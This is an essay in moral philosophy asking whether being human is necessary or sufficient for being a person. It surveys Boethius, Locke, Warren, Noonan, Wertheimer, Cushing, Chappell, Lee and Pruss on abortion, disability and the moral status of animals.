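# Is being human necessary or sufficient for being a person?

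## What the question asks

In moral philosophy, a person is a being with the highest moral standing, which includes a right to life. A human being, in the biological sense, is a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. Everyday English uses the two words almost interchangeably, but philosophers separate them because the answers to some moral questions depend on whether they apply to the same beings. Tom Beauchamp's *The Failure of Theories of Personhood* (1999) lists abortion, infanticide, senile dementia, euthanasia and experiments on animals among the practical problems that writers have tried to settle with a theory of persons. If being human is sufficient for being a person, a human embryo has a right to life, and if it is necessary, a chimpanzee lacks a person's standing, however intelligent it is.

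Those are separate claims, and a philosopher can hold either one without the other.

### Two claims and four positions

Having a ticket is necessary for winning a lottery, because nobody wins without one, but it is not sufficient, because most ticket-holders lose. Norman Swartz (1997), who uses this example in *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions*, defines A as necessary for B if the falsity of A guarantees the falsity of B, and as sufficient for B if the truth of A guarantees the truth of B. The two relations are converses, so if a ticket is necessary for winning, winning is sufficient for having a ticket.

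Put "human" and "person" in place of tickets and wins, and two claims come out.

- The sufficiency claim: every human being is a person. (If x is human, then x is a person.)
- The necessity claim: every person is a human being. (If x is a person, then x is human.)

They look alike, and people swap them in the heat of argument, but neither follows from the other, any more than "every winner has a ticket" implies "every ticket-holder wins". Anyone with a view on both claims holds exactly one of four positions:

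| | Accepts the necessity claim | Rejects the necessity claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the sufficiency claim** | All and only human beings are persons | Every human being is a person, and other beings could be too |
| **Rejects the sufficiency claim** | Only human beings are persons, but not all of them | Being human is neither necessary nor sufficient |

On the standard account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* sets out, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. So only a human being who is not a person would refute the claim that being human is sufficient for being a person. The usual candidates are embryos, newborns and the irreversibly comatose. Only a person who is not a human being would refute the claim that being human is necessary, and the candidates are God, angels, great apes, extraterrestrials and robots.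 A Martian with the standing of a person would refute the necessity claim but not affect the sufficiency claim, so drawing a conclusion about embryos from that case would require a further premise.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, an ideal account of personhood would complete the sentence "Necessarily, x is a person at time t if and only if". The "at time t" matters because a being might be a person at one time and not at another. Arto Laitinen (2007), in *Sorting Out Aspects of Personhood*, assumes that "person", like "student" or "child", can stop applying to someone who still exists. Other philosophers think that anything that is a person is one for as long as it exists. The sufficiency claim covers human beings at every moment of their lives, so a human embryo that is not yet a person would be a counterexample, as would a human being who never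 becomes one.

Accepting either claim leaves open why it is true. Being human might guarantee being a person without being what makes anyone a person, just as winning a lottery guarantees that you had a ticket but isn't why you had one. For example, someone who believes that God gives every human being a soul, and that souls confer moral standing, accepts that being human is sufficient for being a person but gives species membership no moral weight of its own.

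### The senses of the two words

"Human" has two senses, which the American philosopher Mary Anne Warren called genetic and moral in *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion* (1973). In the genetic sense, a human being is a member of the human species. In the moral sense, a human being is a full member of the moral community, which Warren defines as the set of beings with full and equal moral rights. She thought that shifting between the two senses hid the fault in a traditional argument against abortion.

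The question is trivial unless "human" refers to the species. In its moral sense, "human" means what philosophers usually mean by "person", so every human being is a person by definition. Warren asked whether genetic humanity is sufficient for moral humanity, and from then on she used "human" for members of the species and "person" for members of the moral community.

"Person" is even more ambiguous. In law it covers anything that has legal standing, and *Persons*, an encyclopedia entry on the concept, offers the corporation as the most instructive case. Corporations have rights to due process and equal protection, although some rulings have denied them the Fifth Amendment protection against self-incrimination. No corporation belongs to *Homo sapiens*, so being human is not necessary for being a person in the legal sense. Some writers argue that corporations are moral persons too, but this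 needs a separate argument, because legal personhood does not establish moral personhood.

The harder distinction is between the moral and descriptive senses of "person". In the moral sense, calling a being a person grants it the highest moral standing. The descriptive sense means only that the being has certain mental capacities, such as reason and self-awareness, and whether it has rights is a separate question. The same author may use both senses. Beauchamp quotes Michael Tooley, a philosopher known for defending abortion and infanticide, who in 1972 explained being a person as having "a serious right to life" but in 1983 thought it advisable to treat "person" as "a purely descriptive term".

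What counts as a counterexample depends on the sense of "person". A newborn baby is human but cannot yet reason or think of itself as a self. In the descriptive sense, the baby is a counterexample to the claim that being human is sufficient for being a person, and hardly anyone would object. In the moral sense, it is a counterexample only if moral standing depends on having those capacities now, which the two sides dispute.

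Beauchamp instead distinguishes metaphysical from moral personhood. Metaphysical personhood consists entirely of psychological properties that distinguish persons from other things, such as self-consciousness, free will, acting on reasons and command of a language. Moral personhood consists of the capacity to judge actions right or wrong, together with motives that others can judge morally. A being could have the first without the second. His examples are a computer, a dangerous predator and an evil demon, any of which might be rational, purposive and self-conscious without any sense of accountability.

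By "moral personhood" Beauchamp means moral agency, a notion he calls "more descriptive than normative" in a note. The label is easy to misread as the moral sense of "person", a being that has a claim on us. He calls having such a claim moral standing, and he thinks moral agency is sufficient but not necessary for it. Babies and patients with advanced dementia are not moral agents, but in his account whether they have rights is a separate question.

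The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), also contrasts a metaphysical with a moral notion, but his moral notion requires more. It applies only to an accountable agent who has both rights and responsibilities. No infant has responsibilities, so no infant is a person in that sense, even if killing one is as wrong as killing an adult. Dennett's notion therefore differs from the moral sense used in the abortion debate, and it does not settle who is a person in that sense.

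Laitinen's division is the most useful for keeping these things apart. He distinguishes three aspects of personhood and gives each a letter.

- C is having enough of the relevant capacities to a sufficient degree. It is a threshold: once over it, a cleverer being does not have more of C.
- N is normative significance, meaning the dignity, the right to life and the other claims that persons have on everybody else.
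- R is recognition, meaning that others actually respond to someone with the respect or care that is due.

He argues that C grounds N, and that R is a response to N. If people had moral status only because others recognised them, he reasons, a society of consistent racists would wrong nobody, because those it refused to recognise would have no status to violate. He accepts that recognition can be part of personhood in the fullest sense, as long as the basic moral claims do not depend on it.

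The question "is every human being a person?" divides into three, about C, R and N. Newborns lack C, and racism and sexism show that not every human being has had R. Whether every human being has N is disputed, mostly because people disagree about whether N depends on C. Laitinen thinks it does, so he lists the equality of all human beings as a challenge that his view has to meet. He also rejects the claim that being human is necessary for being a person, but his paper assumes that beings of any species can be persons, so it can't be used as evidence against someone who doubts that.

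### Boethius and Locke

The classic definition comes from the Roman philosopher Boethius, who died around 524. He needed it for a theological dispute about how Christ could have two natures and yet be one person. In *A Treatise Against Eutyches and Nestorius*, he reaches it by elimination, asking which kinds of thing can be called persons. He rules out colours and sizes because they exist only as features of something else. Among substances, he says, no one speaks of the person of a stone, of a tree, which has life but no sensation, or of a horse or an ox, which has sensation but no reason. This leaves "a person of a man, of God, of an angel". He also applies the word only to individuals, such as Cicero, and not to man in general.

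Boethius therefore defines a person, in the wording philosophers usually quote, as "an individual substance of a rational nature". Stewart and Rand's translation has "rational creature", which is awkward because Boethius also means the definition to cover God. He says that *persona* was the mask actors wore to play Hecuba or Medea, and that the Romans came to use the word for anyone recognisable by his own characteristics. According to *Boethius's Definition of the Person in Context*, theologians and secular scholars have criticised virtually every element of the definition in the last hundred years, but it has kept its place in Christian theology.

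Boethius rejects the necessity claim, since angels are persons and are not human. His view of the sufficiency claim is less clear. He writes that a man is a person "because he is a rational individual". If that means an individual who can reason, a newborn may not be a person. If it means an individual whose nature is rational, a newborn is already a person, because it belongs to a rational kind. Laitinen places Boethius at the head of the tradition that makes personhood depend on individual capacities, but the word "nature" in his definition fits the other reading, and Boethius does not discuss infants when he builds that definition. Two modern families of theory divide over the same question. On the capacity view, a being is a person because of its own mental capacities. On the kind view, it is a person because of the kind of being it is, even if it lacks the capacities typical of that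 kind.

John Locke asked whether "man" and "person" stand for one idea, a question Boethius had no need to ask. He raised it in *Of Identity and Diversity*, chapter 27 of book II of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, which is about identity over time. He thought earlier writers had become confused by treating "person", "man" and "substance" as one idea when they are "three names standing for three different ideas". For Locke, a man is a living animal of a certain shape. A person is "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection", and that can consider itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places.

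He separates the first idea from the second with a story about a parrot, which he quotes at length from "an author of great note". The author heard it from Prince Maurice, who had once governed in Brazil. The prince had heard of an old parrot that answered questions like a reasonable creature, so he sent for it. The parrot remarked on the company of white men in the room, took the prince for some general or other, and told him that it belonged to a Portuguese and looked after the chickens. When the prince laughed, it replied that it knew how to do the job very well, and clucked. The prince did not know the language, so he used two interpreters. He questioned them separately, and their accounts agreed.

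Locke's argument does not depend on the story being true. If this parrot and all its kind had always talked like that, he says, people would have taken them for a race of rational animals, but he thinks no one would have called them men. He thinks it equally clear that a creature of human shape with no more reason all its life than a cat would still be a man, though "a dull irrational man".

Locke uses the parrot to argue that being rational does not make a creature a *man*. He defines "person" only in the next section, and the parrot meets that definition only if it can also think of itself as the same self over time. The passage alone therefore does not show that the parrot is a person who is not human, or that the dull man is a human being who is not a person. Locke's definition is also descriptive. He calls "person" a "forensic term", a term of the law court, but he has in mind who answers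 for which deeds. If a prince's soul, with all its memories, entered a cobbler's body, the result would be the same person as the prince and accountable only for what the prince had done, though everyone else would take him for the same cobbler. Neither the parrot story nor the cobbler story bears on whether the dull man has a right to life. Nearly three centuries later, Warren and Tooley made that right depend on capacities of roughly the sort Locke described.

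### In fact, in any possible case, or by definition

Either claim can be stronger or weaker. Someone who says that every person is a human being may mean only that there are currently no other persons. Dennett comes close to this when he calls "person" and "human being" "locally coextensive or almost coextensive", meaning that here and now they apply to nearly the same individuals. He writes that human beings are the only persons we recognise, and that we recognise almost all human beings as persons. His exceptions are infants, people with severe mental disabilities, and people whom psychiatrists have declared insane, who he says are denied personhood or some important part of it. These claims describe whom we recognise as persons, and we might be failing to recognise some.

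Claims about how things actually stand rely on observation. Beauchamp points to apes that have learned some language and appear to refer to themselves, and to the few animals that seem to recognize their own reflection. Laitinen reports a bolder claim from the philosopher David DeGrazia's work, that at least five nonhuman persons already exist, all of them animals trained by humans to use language. Whether these animals count as persons depends on which capacities matter and how much of them is enough, and observation can't settle that.

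A stronger claim is that nothing *could* be a person without being human. The plain "if … then" of logic is too weak to express this, since it holds between any two truths, as in "If elephants have four legs, then the sun is made of gas". The ideal account of personhood therefore begins with "Necessarily". The main evidence about the stronger claim comes from imagined beings. Dennett finds it easy to contemplate persons on other planets with a very different biology. Beauchamp gives the general reason, which is that the relevant psychological properties are "only contingently connected to being human", so a member of another species, or a computer, could have them. Both remarks count against the claim if capacities are what make a person, but they count much less against someone who denies that.

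The most ambitious version is that the meanings of the words settle the matter, as they settle that bachelors are unmarried. The evidence here is how competent speakers talk, and some of it supports this version. Beauchamp says the common-sense concept of a person is, roughly, the concept of a human being. Locke concedes that in ordinary speech "the same person, and the same man, stand for one and the same thing". But Christians have spoken for centuries of three persons in one God, and nobody thinks they are misusing the word.

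A claim can also be true by definition without settling a moral question. Warren observes that, in the moral sense of "human", it is true by definition that all human beings have full moral rights. This does not settle whether an embryo is human in that sense. Likewise, if "person" means "member of *Homo sapiens*", then every embryo of the species is a person, but nothing follows about whether anyone may kill it.

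A claim that is true by definition is true in every possible case, and a claim that is true in every possible case is true in fact, but the reverse doesn't follow. So a single real nonhuman person would refute every version of the necessity claim, while a merely possible one would not refute the version that says only that every actual person is human. A philosopher can also hold the necessity and sufficiency claims at different strengths, for instance by holding that every possible human being is a person but that human beings merely happen to be the only persons. In the table above, such a philosopher belongs with those who reject the necessity claim, because the dispute between the four positions is mainly about what could be the case.

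## The view that all and only human beings are persons

In *Against "Humanism"*, the philosopher Simon Cushing (2003) calls the view that all and only human beings are persons "humanism". He opposes it, but he thinks the vast majority of people outside philosophy hold it. The best-known arguments for it mostly support the claim that all human beings are persons, and there is much less support for the claim that only human beings are.

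### Noonan's criterion

In *An Almost Absolute Value in History*, John Noonan (1970) defends the traditional Christian position on abortion with a simple test of who counts as human: "if you are conceived by human parents, you are human." Theologians had asked when a fetus receives a rational soul. Noonan thought one could put their question in secular terms by replacing "rational soul" with "human", and he read their answer as a refusal to discriminate among human beings by their varying potential.

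Much of Noonan's case is against adding any further test for being a person. One popular test is viability, the ability to survive outside the womb. Noonan replies that viability depends on technology, since artificial incubation might one day make a fetus viable at any age. He adds that viability does not end dependence, since a three-year-old whom nobody looks after will die as surely as an early fetus outside the womb.

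Others think a being must have experience to be human, which means having lived, suffered and remembered. But an embryo responds to touch after eight weeks, and Noonan asks whether an adult who has lost his memory to aphasia has also lost his humanity. Requiring particular experiences, such as loving or learning, could exclude people who have failed to love or learn.

Noonan's positive argument is that the new being receives its genetic code at conception, and that this code is "the biological carrier of the possibility of human wisdom". He adds that a man's ejaculate contains about 200 million sperm, of which one has a chance of becoming a zygote, whereas about four in five zygotes go on to develop. Few people would blame someone for shooting into a bush if the chance that a man was there were one in 200 million, but most would if it were four in five. Noonan uses the figures to show that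 conception is a real discontinuity, and so a non-arbitrary place to draw the line, rather than to prove that an embryo is human. He concedes that the argument would be different if only one conceived child in ten came to term.

Noonan's criterion gives a sufficient condition for being human. His reasons for it would be just as good if angels or Martians were also persons, so they do not show that only human beings are persons. The criterion also doesn't explain why being biologically human gives a being rights. Noonan builds that moral claim into the word "human". To call a being human, he says, was to say that it had "a destiny to decide for itself". A genetic code alone can't establish that. As Cushing observes, hair and toenail clippings contain human DNA, but they are not persons. Noonan can reply that toenails are not conceived, but then the genetic code is not what matters, or at least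 not all that matters.

### "What is it?"

The American philosopher Roger Wertheimer (1971), in *Understanding the Abortion Argument*, helps to explain why so many people infer that someone is a person from the fact that they are human, without noticing the inference. He drew on published arguments and discussions with some two hundred students. He says that in the abortion debate "a human life", "a human being" and "a person" are "virtually interchangeable", and that, apart from what he calls monstrosities, every member of the species is a person by birth at the latest.

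Some people told Wertheimer that a baby becomes a person only months after birth, once it is self-conscious or has a personality. He thinks this disagreement is almost entirely verbal, because the same people admit that nobody may kill a day-old infant for any reason that would not equally justify killing a two-year-old. In his view, we can often find out what someone means by "human being" by looking at how that person thinks we should treat the creature in question.

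Wertheimer says that the crucial question about a fetus is "What is it?" and not "How much is it worth?". When a defender of abortion asks what a zygote has that is so valuable, the opponent answers that it has nothing of the kind, but it is a human being, so killing it is wrong. When the opponent asks what an infant has that a fetus lacks, the defender likewise answers that the infant has nothing so valuable, but the fetus is not a human being. Neither of them works out a creature's status from a list of valuable properties. If Wertheimer has described them correctly, a philosopher who demands to know which valuable property makes human beings persons is asking for something that neither side relies on.

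That is a serious point in humanism's favour, though it doesn't establish Noonan's conclusion. Wertheimer thinks both sides use the same argument, which can be followed in either direction, and that people go one way or the other because they respond differently to the same facts. He concludes that it is neither true nor false that a fetus is a human being, and that the abortion laws of the time were illegitimate because the state could not show that a fetus is a human being.

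Wertheimer's account doesn't support the necessity claim either. In a debate about abortion, every candidate for personhood has human parents, so using "person" and "human being" interchangeably excludes none of them. In the same paper, he says we can't settle in advance whether robots with a psychology like ours should have civil rights, because he would first want to know what it is like to live with one. In the later *The Relevance of Speciesism to Life Sciences Practices*, he says the two terms are distinct, though people freely swap them in conversation, and that human beings "have never supposed that only human beings can be our moral equals".

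### Teichman against the personists

Jenny Teichman, a Cambridge philosopher, defended what she called humanism in her textbook *Social Ethics* (1996). According to Hiorth's *Review of Jenny Teichman Social Ethics* (1997), her ethics rests on the principles that human life is intrinsically valuable, or sacred in a religious or secular sense, and that human beings have natural rights. She opposes philosophers she calls personists, including Peter Singer, Michael Tooley, Ronald Dworkin and Jonathan Glover. As she describes them, they think that a victim's being human is no part of what makes killing wrong, deny that a fetus or young infant is a person, and would allow someone to kill it if nobody wanted it.

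Teichman objects partly to the word "person" itself. According to a Polish review of her book, *Etyka społeczna* (2003), her second principle is that every human being, and not only a person, has certain inalienable rights. So she can accept that a newborn is not a person in the descriptive sense but deny that this affects its rights. This amounts to accepting that being human is sufficient for being a person in the moral sense.

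It is less clear whether she also needs the claim that only humans are persons. Cushing treats her as a representative of the "all and only" view, but neither of her two principles contains the word "only". He also quotes her suggestion that speciesism, the preference for one's own species, might be a good "ism" like egalitarianism or patriotism. But patriotism is a poor model for excluding anyone from personhood, because a patriot can put compatriots first without thinking that foreigners have no right to life.

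### Usage and past exclusions

Ordinary usage, unlike Noonan's arguments, supports both halves of humanism. Sapontzis (1981) notes that the first definition of "person" in *Webster's New Collegiate Dictionary* is "a human being", and that the second contrasts a human being with an animal or thing. He also argues that people do not consider obviously nonhuman science-fiction creatures, such as space spiders, to be persons. In any case, he says, our concepts developed to deal with ordinary experience, so invented creatures can only prompt speculation about how those concepts might change.

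Wertheimer's *Understanding Speciesism* disputes a claim in one of Sapontzis's books that stories treat nonhumans as our equals only when they look human, like Mr Spock in *Star Trek*. Wertheimer calls this a gross distortion and points to the crowd in the *Star Wars* cantina and to the gods, elves and imps of older stories.

The dictionary is weak evidence for a different reason, namely that it records what speakers usually apply a word to. Nearly everyone we call a person is human, so "a human being" would be a serviceable first definition whether or not the word's meaning excluded nonhumans. Stipulating that it does exclude them would not help. As Wertheimer said in 1971, anyone who recommends a definition in this debate has to appeal to the matters under dispute, so people would have to agree on the facts before they could agree on the definition.

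The argument from past exclusions has more moral force. Noonan uses it against the claim that a fetus does not count because society does not perceive it as human. If humanity depended on recognition, he argues, a society could take it away, and societies have acted as though they could. Rome denied slaves most human rights, and the Chinese Communists treated landlords as "non-persons". He warns that excluding one group sets a precedent for excluding others. Wertheimer adds the example of white slaveholders, some of them otherwise decent men, who sincerely believed that black people did not belong to the moral community. The reply to them was to examine the differences between black and white people one by one and show that none could justify slavery. In *Understanding Speciesism* he argues more generally that people were moved to extend equality by the insistence that the oppressed were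 fellow human beings, not by any appeal to their sentience or self-consciousness.

This history is a good reason to distrust any new test that human beings must pass to count as persons, especially when the people who set it stand to gain, but it doesn't show that every such test is mistaken. The slaves and landlords included thinking, speaking adults, and the way those adults were treated is as wrong on a capacity view as on Noonan's. The word "human" didn't protect the slaves either, while their owners denied that they were fully human. Noonan can answer that who someone's parents are is a fact no society can change. But this history gives no reason to exclude nonhumans. If anything, it counts against excluding them, because in each case people excluded somebody who should have been included.

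### Why should the two classes coincide?

Cushing separates two versions of humanism that "all and only" runs together.

- Necessary humanism: every innocent biological human is a person, and no other being could possibly be one.
- Terrestrial humanism: every innocent biological human is a person, and in the world as we know it no other being is one.

The word "innocent" sets aside the idea that murderers forfeit their personhood, which Cushing finds implausible anyway. He grants that necessary humanism is not contradictory, but he thinks it is morally arbitrary and rejects it because of an imagined being, the film alien E.T. That case does not refute terrestrial humanism, since E.T. does not exist in the world as we know it.

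Terrestrial humanism says that the biological class of humans and the moral class of persons happen to have exactly the same members. It looks like the sensible version of humanism, but the match needs an explanation. If being human is what makes a being a person, and nothing else could, then no possible nonhuman would be a person, and the view becomes necessary humanism again. If something else can make a being a person, the terrestrial humanist has to explain why no nonhuman we know of has it. And if that same thing is what makes human beings persons, every human being must have it.

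Moral agency is an obvious candidate for what makes human beings persons. Cushing does not object to using species as a rough guide to moral agency, just as Cushing does not object to passing over men when looking for a surrogate mother. But babies are not moral agents, so a humanist who makes agency a requirement for personhood contradicts the claim that all human beings are persons.

Noonan would appeal to potential, since he values the genetic code for the wisdom it makes possible. Cushing argues against this kind of reply on three grounds: a potential voter does not yet have a voter's rights, some primates might achieve moral agency with enough training, and some human beings will never achieve it. The last point is the hardest for Noonan to answer. He can say that these human beings also carry the code, but in their case it may not make wisdom possible. The theologians he was translating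 could better explain why the classes of human beings and persons coincide, since on their view God gives a rational soul to every human being and to no other animal. Noonan loses this explanation when he replaces "rational soul" with "human", and he doesn't offer another.

Another reply treats "human" as shorthand for characteristics that matter morally. Bonnie Steinbock (1978), in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, reports Bernard Williams's view that belonging to the species has no special moral significance in itself, but that calling people human reminds us of these characteristics. Williams was not looking for uniquely human characteristics, and he includes the capacity to feel pain. Other animals also feel pain, so this reply gives up the claim that only human beings are persons.

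In the version Cushing considers most sophisticated, moral agents are persons automatically and may grant the same status to others, much as a country naturalises foreigners. If they grant it to every human infant and no chimpanzees, the class of persons matches the class of human beings. Cushing objects that agents with this power could just as well grant it to white infants and refuse the rest. Noonan and Teichman can't defend their view this way, because Noonan insists that social recognition "follows a real event in the objective order", and no one has the power to grant natural rights.

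Teichman could refuse to give a further reason, since she regards her principles as bedrock. Williams seems to have reached a similar view. Christopher Grau quotes him as saying that the attitude critics call speciesism is "more revealingly called 'humanism'" and is not a prejudice. *Understanding Speciesism* argues that the charge of arbitrariness could be made against rationality or sentience in the same way. If a humanist explains the importance of being human by some other property, critics say that this property is the real criterion, and if the humanist offers no such explanation, they call the criterion arbitrary. This is a fair defence of treating humanity as sufficient, which is all Wertheimer uses it for. But a principle about the rights of human beings doesn't cover chimpanzees, so the claim that no chimpanzee is a person needs a separate argument.

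The most promising reply is the kind view's reading of Boethius, that every member of a rational kind is a person. Cushing says he has tried to consider all intelligible versions of humanism, but he never discusses this one. He comes closest in a note rejecting the idea that children already have the capacity for moral agency and need only acquire the skill. He objects that some severely disabled people lack even the capacity to develop it, but the kind view is meant to include them because of the nature of their kind. The view would explain why all and only human beings on Earth are persons, provided that no other animal here has a rational nature. It also means giving up necessary humanism, since a non-human kind could be rational. On the account in a 2016 Public Discourse essay, which grounds human dignity in rational nature, Kryptonians (Superman's people) would have that nature too.

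## The view that every human being is a person, and others could be

On this view, being human is sufficient for being a person but not necessary. Every newborn baby is a person, and Superman would be one too. The view is attractive because it protects every human being without denying that angels or intelligent beings on other planets could have the same standing. But its defenders have to explain what a newborn, a patient with advanced dementia and Superman have in common that a pig lacks.

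### Humans who lack the capacities

People usually explain why they matter more than pigs by pointing out that they can talk, reason and hold one another to account. Peter Singer and Tom Regan, two well-known philosophical defenders of animals, reply that if animals' inability to speak justifies treating them differently, it also justifies treating human beings that way when brain damage prevents them from speaking. Cora Diamond (1978) reports their argument in *Eating Meat and Eating People*.

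The same argument applies to other capacities. Any standard that excludes pigs and dogs also excludes newborns and some people with severe cognitive disabilities. As with Noonan's appeal to potential, the hardest cases are human beings who never had the capacities and never will.

The natural reply is that these are human beings and pigs are not. Critics call this speciesism. Chappell (2011), in *On the very idea of criteria for personhood*, defends the reply and distinguishes two versions of the charge. The first is that favouring human beings is arbitrary discrimination, like racism. The second, slightly deeper version is that species is a biological detail, and no important moral distinction should rest on such a detail.

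In *The Basis of Human Moral Status*, S. Matthew Liao (2010) says philosophers tend either to concede that some human beings lack rights or to become speciesists. He defines speciesism as favouring one species "without sufficient justification". On that definition, drawing a line at species is not speciesist if there is a good enough reason to draw it there.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* lists three ways of meeting the challenge. The first is to find an individual attribute that more human beings share. The second is to grant some human beings full status indirectly, by "courtesy" or "proxy". The third is to base status on species membership or on a broader idea of humanity. Indirect status won't satisfy people who think a newborn has a right to life of its own, so they mostly try the first and third. If an explanation appeals to something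 that usually goes with being human, rather than to being human itself, a human being who lacks it is a counterexample.

### Personhood as an ideal

Chappell thinks the argument goes wrong by treating reason and self-awareness as tests that a being must pass to count as a person. (Chappell calls the sufficiency claim "humanism", using the word more loosely than Cushing does.) Some of the tests that philosophers have proposed are so hard to pass that they exclude obvious persons. If persons must believe that they are continuing selves, as Tooley once required, then David Hume and most Buddhists are not persons. If persons must be able to communicate, then Jean-Dominique Bauby, the author of *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, would have stopped being one after his stroke if he had not worked out how to signal with an eyelid. Chappell admits that a more careful list of tests could avoid such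 results, so they don't refute the capacity view.

Chappell also finds it odd that philosophers such as Singer seem to adopt a criterion for personhood because it fits our intuitions about who matters, and then use it to reject our intuition that killing a disabled baby is wrong. It is unclear why the first intuitions should override the second, though Chappell suspects that every systematic moral theory has this problem.

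The main objection is that the capacity view gets the order wrong. We first recognise a creature as a person, nearly always by seeing that it is human, rather than checking it for rationality to decide whether to treat it as one. We then look for signs of rationality because rationality is characteristic of persons.

Parents are Chappell's clearest example. A mother asks her three-day-old baby whether it would like more milk. She knows it can't answer, but she isn't joking. Chappell calls this attitude proleptic, meaning that the mother treats the child as already having capacities that it will have later. Years of such treatment help the child develop them. In another example, a toddler staggers over and drops a book in his sister's lap, and his mother tells him how kind he is to share it. Before she spoke, there was perhaps no fact about what he was doing. He learns from her to see it as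 giving, and so it becomes a gift. Parents who waited for proof of each capacity before responding to it would do their children terrible damage.

Children learn to talk in much the same way. A baby babbles all the sounds a human mouth can make, including the Welsh *ll* that many English adults can't manage. Its parents respond to the sounds that occur in their own language, and the baby gradually settles on those, then learns to combine them, and then learns when to use the combinations. The first word of Chappell's first child was "tiger", and she came to have the word because her parents treated her as if she already had it.

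This is a convincing account of how children become rational, but it gives much less support to the claim that a newborn is already a person. A defender of the capacity view can agree that parents should talk to babies as if they understood, because this helps them become persons. Chappell sometimes goes further, saying that by charitably interpreting someone as a person "I make him a person". If that were literally true, a baby whom nobody treated as a person would not be one, and personhood would depend on recognition, as Noonan feared.

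Chappell avoids this result by using species to determine who counts as a person. We give every human being the right to free speech, including babies and people who will never speak, because human beings are a kind of creature that characteristically speaks. It would be ridiculous to give that right to a horse. Likewise, parents can sensibly offer cello lessons to a child who is sure to waste them, but not to a goldfish. Treating someone as a person requires only that they belong to a kind that characteristically includes reasoners, even if we don't expect them ever to reason. Chappell adds that this is why speciesism is not like racism or sexism, since horses are a different kind of creature with a different sort of well-being, while women and members of other races are the same kind of creature as other human beings.

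Part of this argument uses species as evidence. We expect conversation from children and not from fridges because we know what each is generally like. But better evidence about the individual overrides this general knowledge, and doctors sometimes know that a particular child will never speak.

Chappell has a better point about well-being. A creature's species determines what counts as health or harm for it, so never learning to talk is a misfortune for a child but not for a foal. Species does matter here, and not merely as a sign of something else. Still, a critic could accept all this and deny that the child has a right to life that an equally intelligent ape lacks, because what is good for a creature doesn't determine how much its good counts.

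Chappell also allows that a single exceptional parrot or chimpanzee might count as a person because of what it could do, even if it were untypical of its species. So for Chappell, a being can qualify through either its own capacities or those characteristic of its kind. Defenders of the capacity view agree that a being's own capacities can make it a person, but Chappell's examples do not quite explain why the capacities characteristic of its kind should do so too.

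### A rational nature

In *Having a Rational Nature as the Basis for Being a Subject of Rights*, the bioethicist Patrick Lee (2017) argues that every human being has the capacity for reason, though not always in a form they can use. He rejects the idea that disabled people have rights because typical members of their kind can reason. If something grounds a being's rights, he says, "that very entity" must have it.

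People keep their rights while they are asleep and not reasoning, so Lee infers that rights must rest on the capacity to reason and not on its exercise. But someone can have a capacity without being able to use it yet. An eighteen-year-old can truthfully say that she can run a marathon if she means after eight or ten weeks of training. Lee calls this a radical capacity, one that a being has by nature but may need time or healing to use. A human embryo, unlike a dog embryo, has a radical capacity for reason, because in the right environment it will develop itself into something that reasons.

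The capacity view usually requires a capacity that is ready for use. Lee replies that readiness is only a later stage of the same capacity. He argues that an embryo differs in kind from the sperm and egg, but only in degree from the adult it becomes. He thinks a difference of degree cannot justify treating individuals of the same kind in radically different ways, so an individual must have rights from the time it begins to exist as a member of that kind. Lee and the legal philosopher Robert George had already argued, in *The Nature and Basis of Human Dignity* (2008), against making full moral worth depend on an "immediately exercisable capacity" for self-consciousness or deliberation.

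Lee supports this by imagining that a brain disease has put him in a coma. He will wake up, but with none of his memories or skills, and will have to learn again how to walk and talk. It would plainly be wrong to kill him. His past consciousness can't be the reason, he argues, because every trace of it has gone. The clearest explanation is that he still has a nature that orients him towards a rational life, and an embryo has that too.

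The principle about degrees is too strong. Most people think it fair that adults can vote and small children can't, although the difference between them is one of development. Lee accepts that some rights, such as the right to a scholarship, vary with ability, but he thinks basic rights do not, which is the claim the capacity view denies. The coma case is more persuasive, but a simpler explanation is that killing the patient would deprive him of a valuable future. Don Marquis, whom Lee cites, bases his case against abortion on that idea, which doesn't require the patient to be a person already.

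Human beings who will never reason pose the main difficulty for this view. Lee reports an objection from Marquis and Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher at Oxford, that some bodies kept alive after brain death, and some infants with anencephaly (a condition in which much of the brain never forms), are human but lack even a radical capacity for reason. Lee replies that a body with no brain and no power to grow one is no longer a human being, because the human being has died. He says an anencephalic infant does have the radical capacity, but something is impeding it, and surgeons may one day learn to correct the problem. He thinks nobody can rule out recovery as long as some part of the brain remains.

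Failing to rule out a capacity does not show that it exists. Lee's answer about brain death also changes the claim under discussion. He holds that a nature that confers rational powers, more than its genome, makes an individual human, so a being without the radical capacity for reason "would not be a human being". This guarantees that every human being has a rational nature, but only because "human" no longer means simply a member of *Homo sapiens*. Even if Lee is right about every case, his argument rests moral status on rational nature, and species matters only because every member of ours supposedly has that nature.

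Alexander Pruss (2001), in *I Was Once a Fetus*, reaches a similar conclusion with a short argument about identity, which he puts in the first person:

1. I was once a fetus.
2. Being a person is essential to me, so nothing that is not a person could be me.
3. Therefore that fetus was a person.

He spends most of the paper on the first premise. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that the fetus was some other being. If it still exists, its body is now exactly the same as his, and two organisms can't have one body. If it no longer exists, something must have ended it, but its parts went on growing and it lost nothing important except the umbilical cord. He argues that there was no moment at which one organism replaced another, because nothing significant happens to an organism in two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). He was never the sperm and egg, however, because they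 were two things before they fused and he has always been one.

The second premise gets much less attention, and it is the weaker one. Pruss thinks he was a fetus because he is an organism with a continuous history. But an organism might exist before it is a person, just as Pruss existed before he was a philosopher. McMahan (2015) concludes in *On 'Modal Personism'* that if he were essentially a human organism, he would have "once existed as a non-person". He also rejects the first premise, because cases such as brain transplants and conjoined twins who share a body convince him that we are not organisms. He thinks each of us is essentially a conscious mind, so none of us was ever a fetus too undeveloped for consciousness.

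Pruss says that his case against abortion would hold even if a fetus were not a person, since killing it would still deprive the same individual of a whole life. That may be so, but the case would then no longer support the claim that being human is sufficient for being a person. His argument also starts from someone who can say "I", so at most it shows that anyone who has become a person always was one. It doesn't cover a human being who never acquires the capacities. Nor does it depend on our species, since a Martian philosopher could say the same about having once been a Martian embryo.

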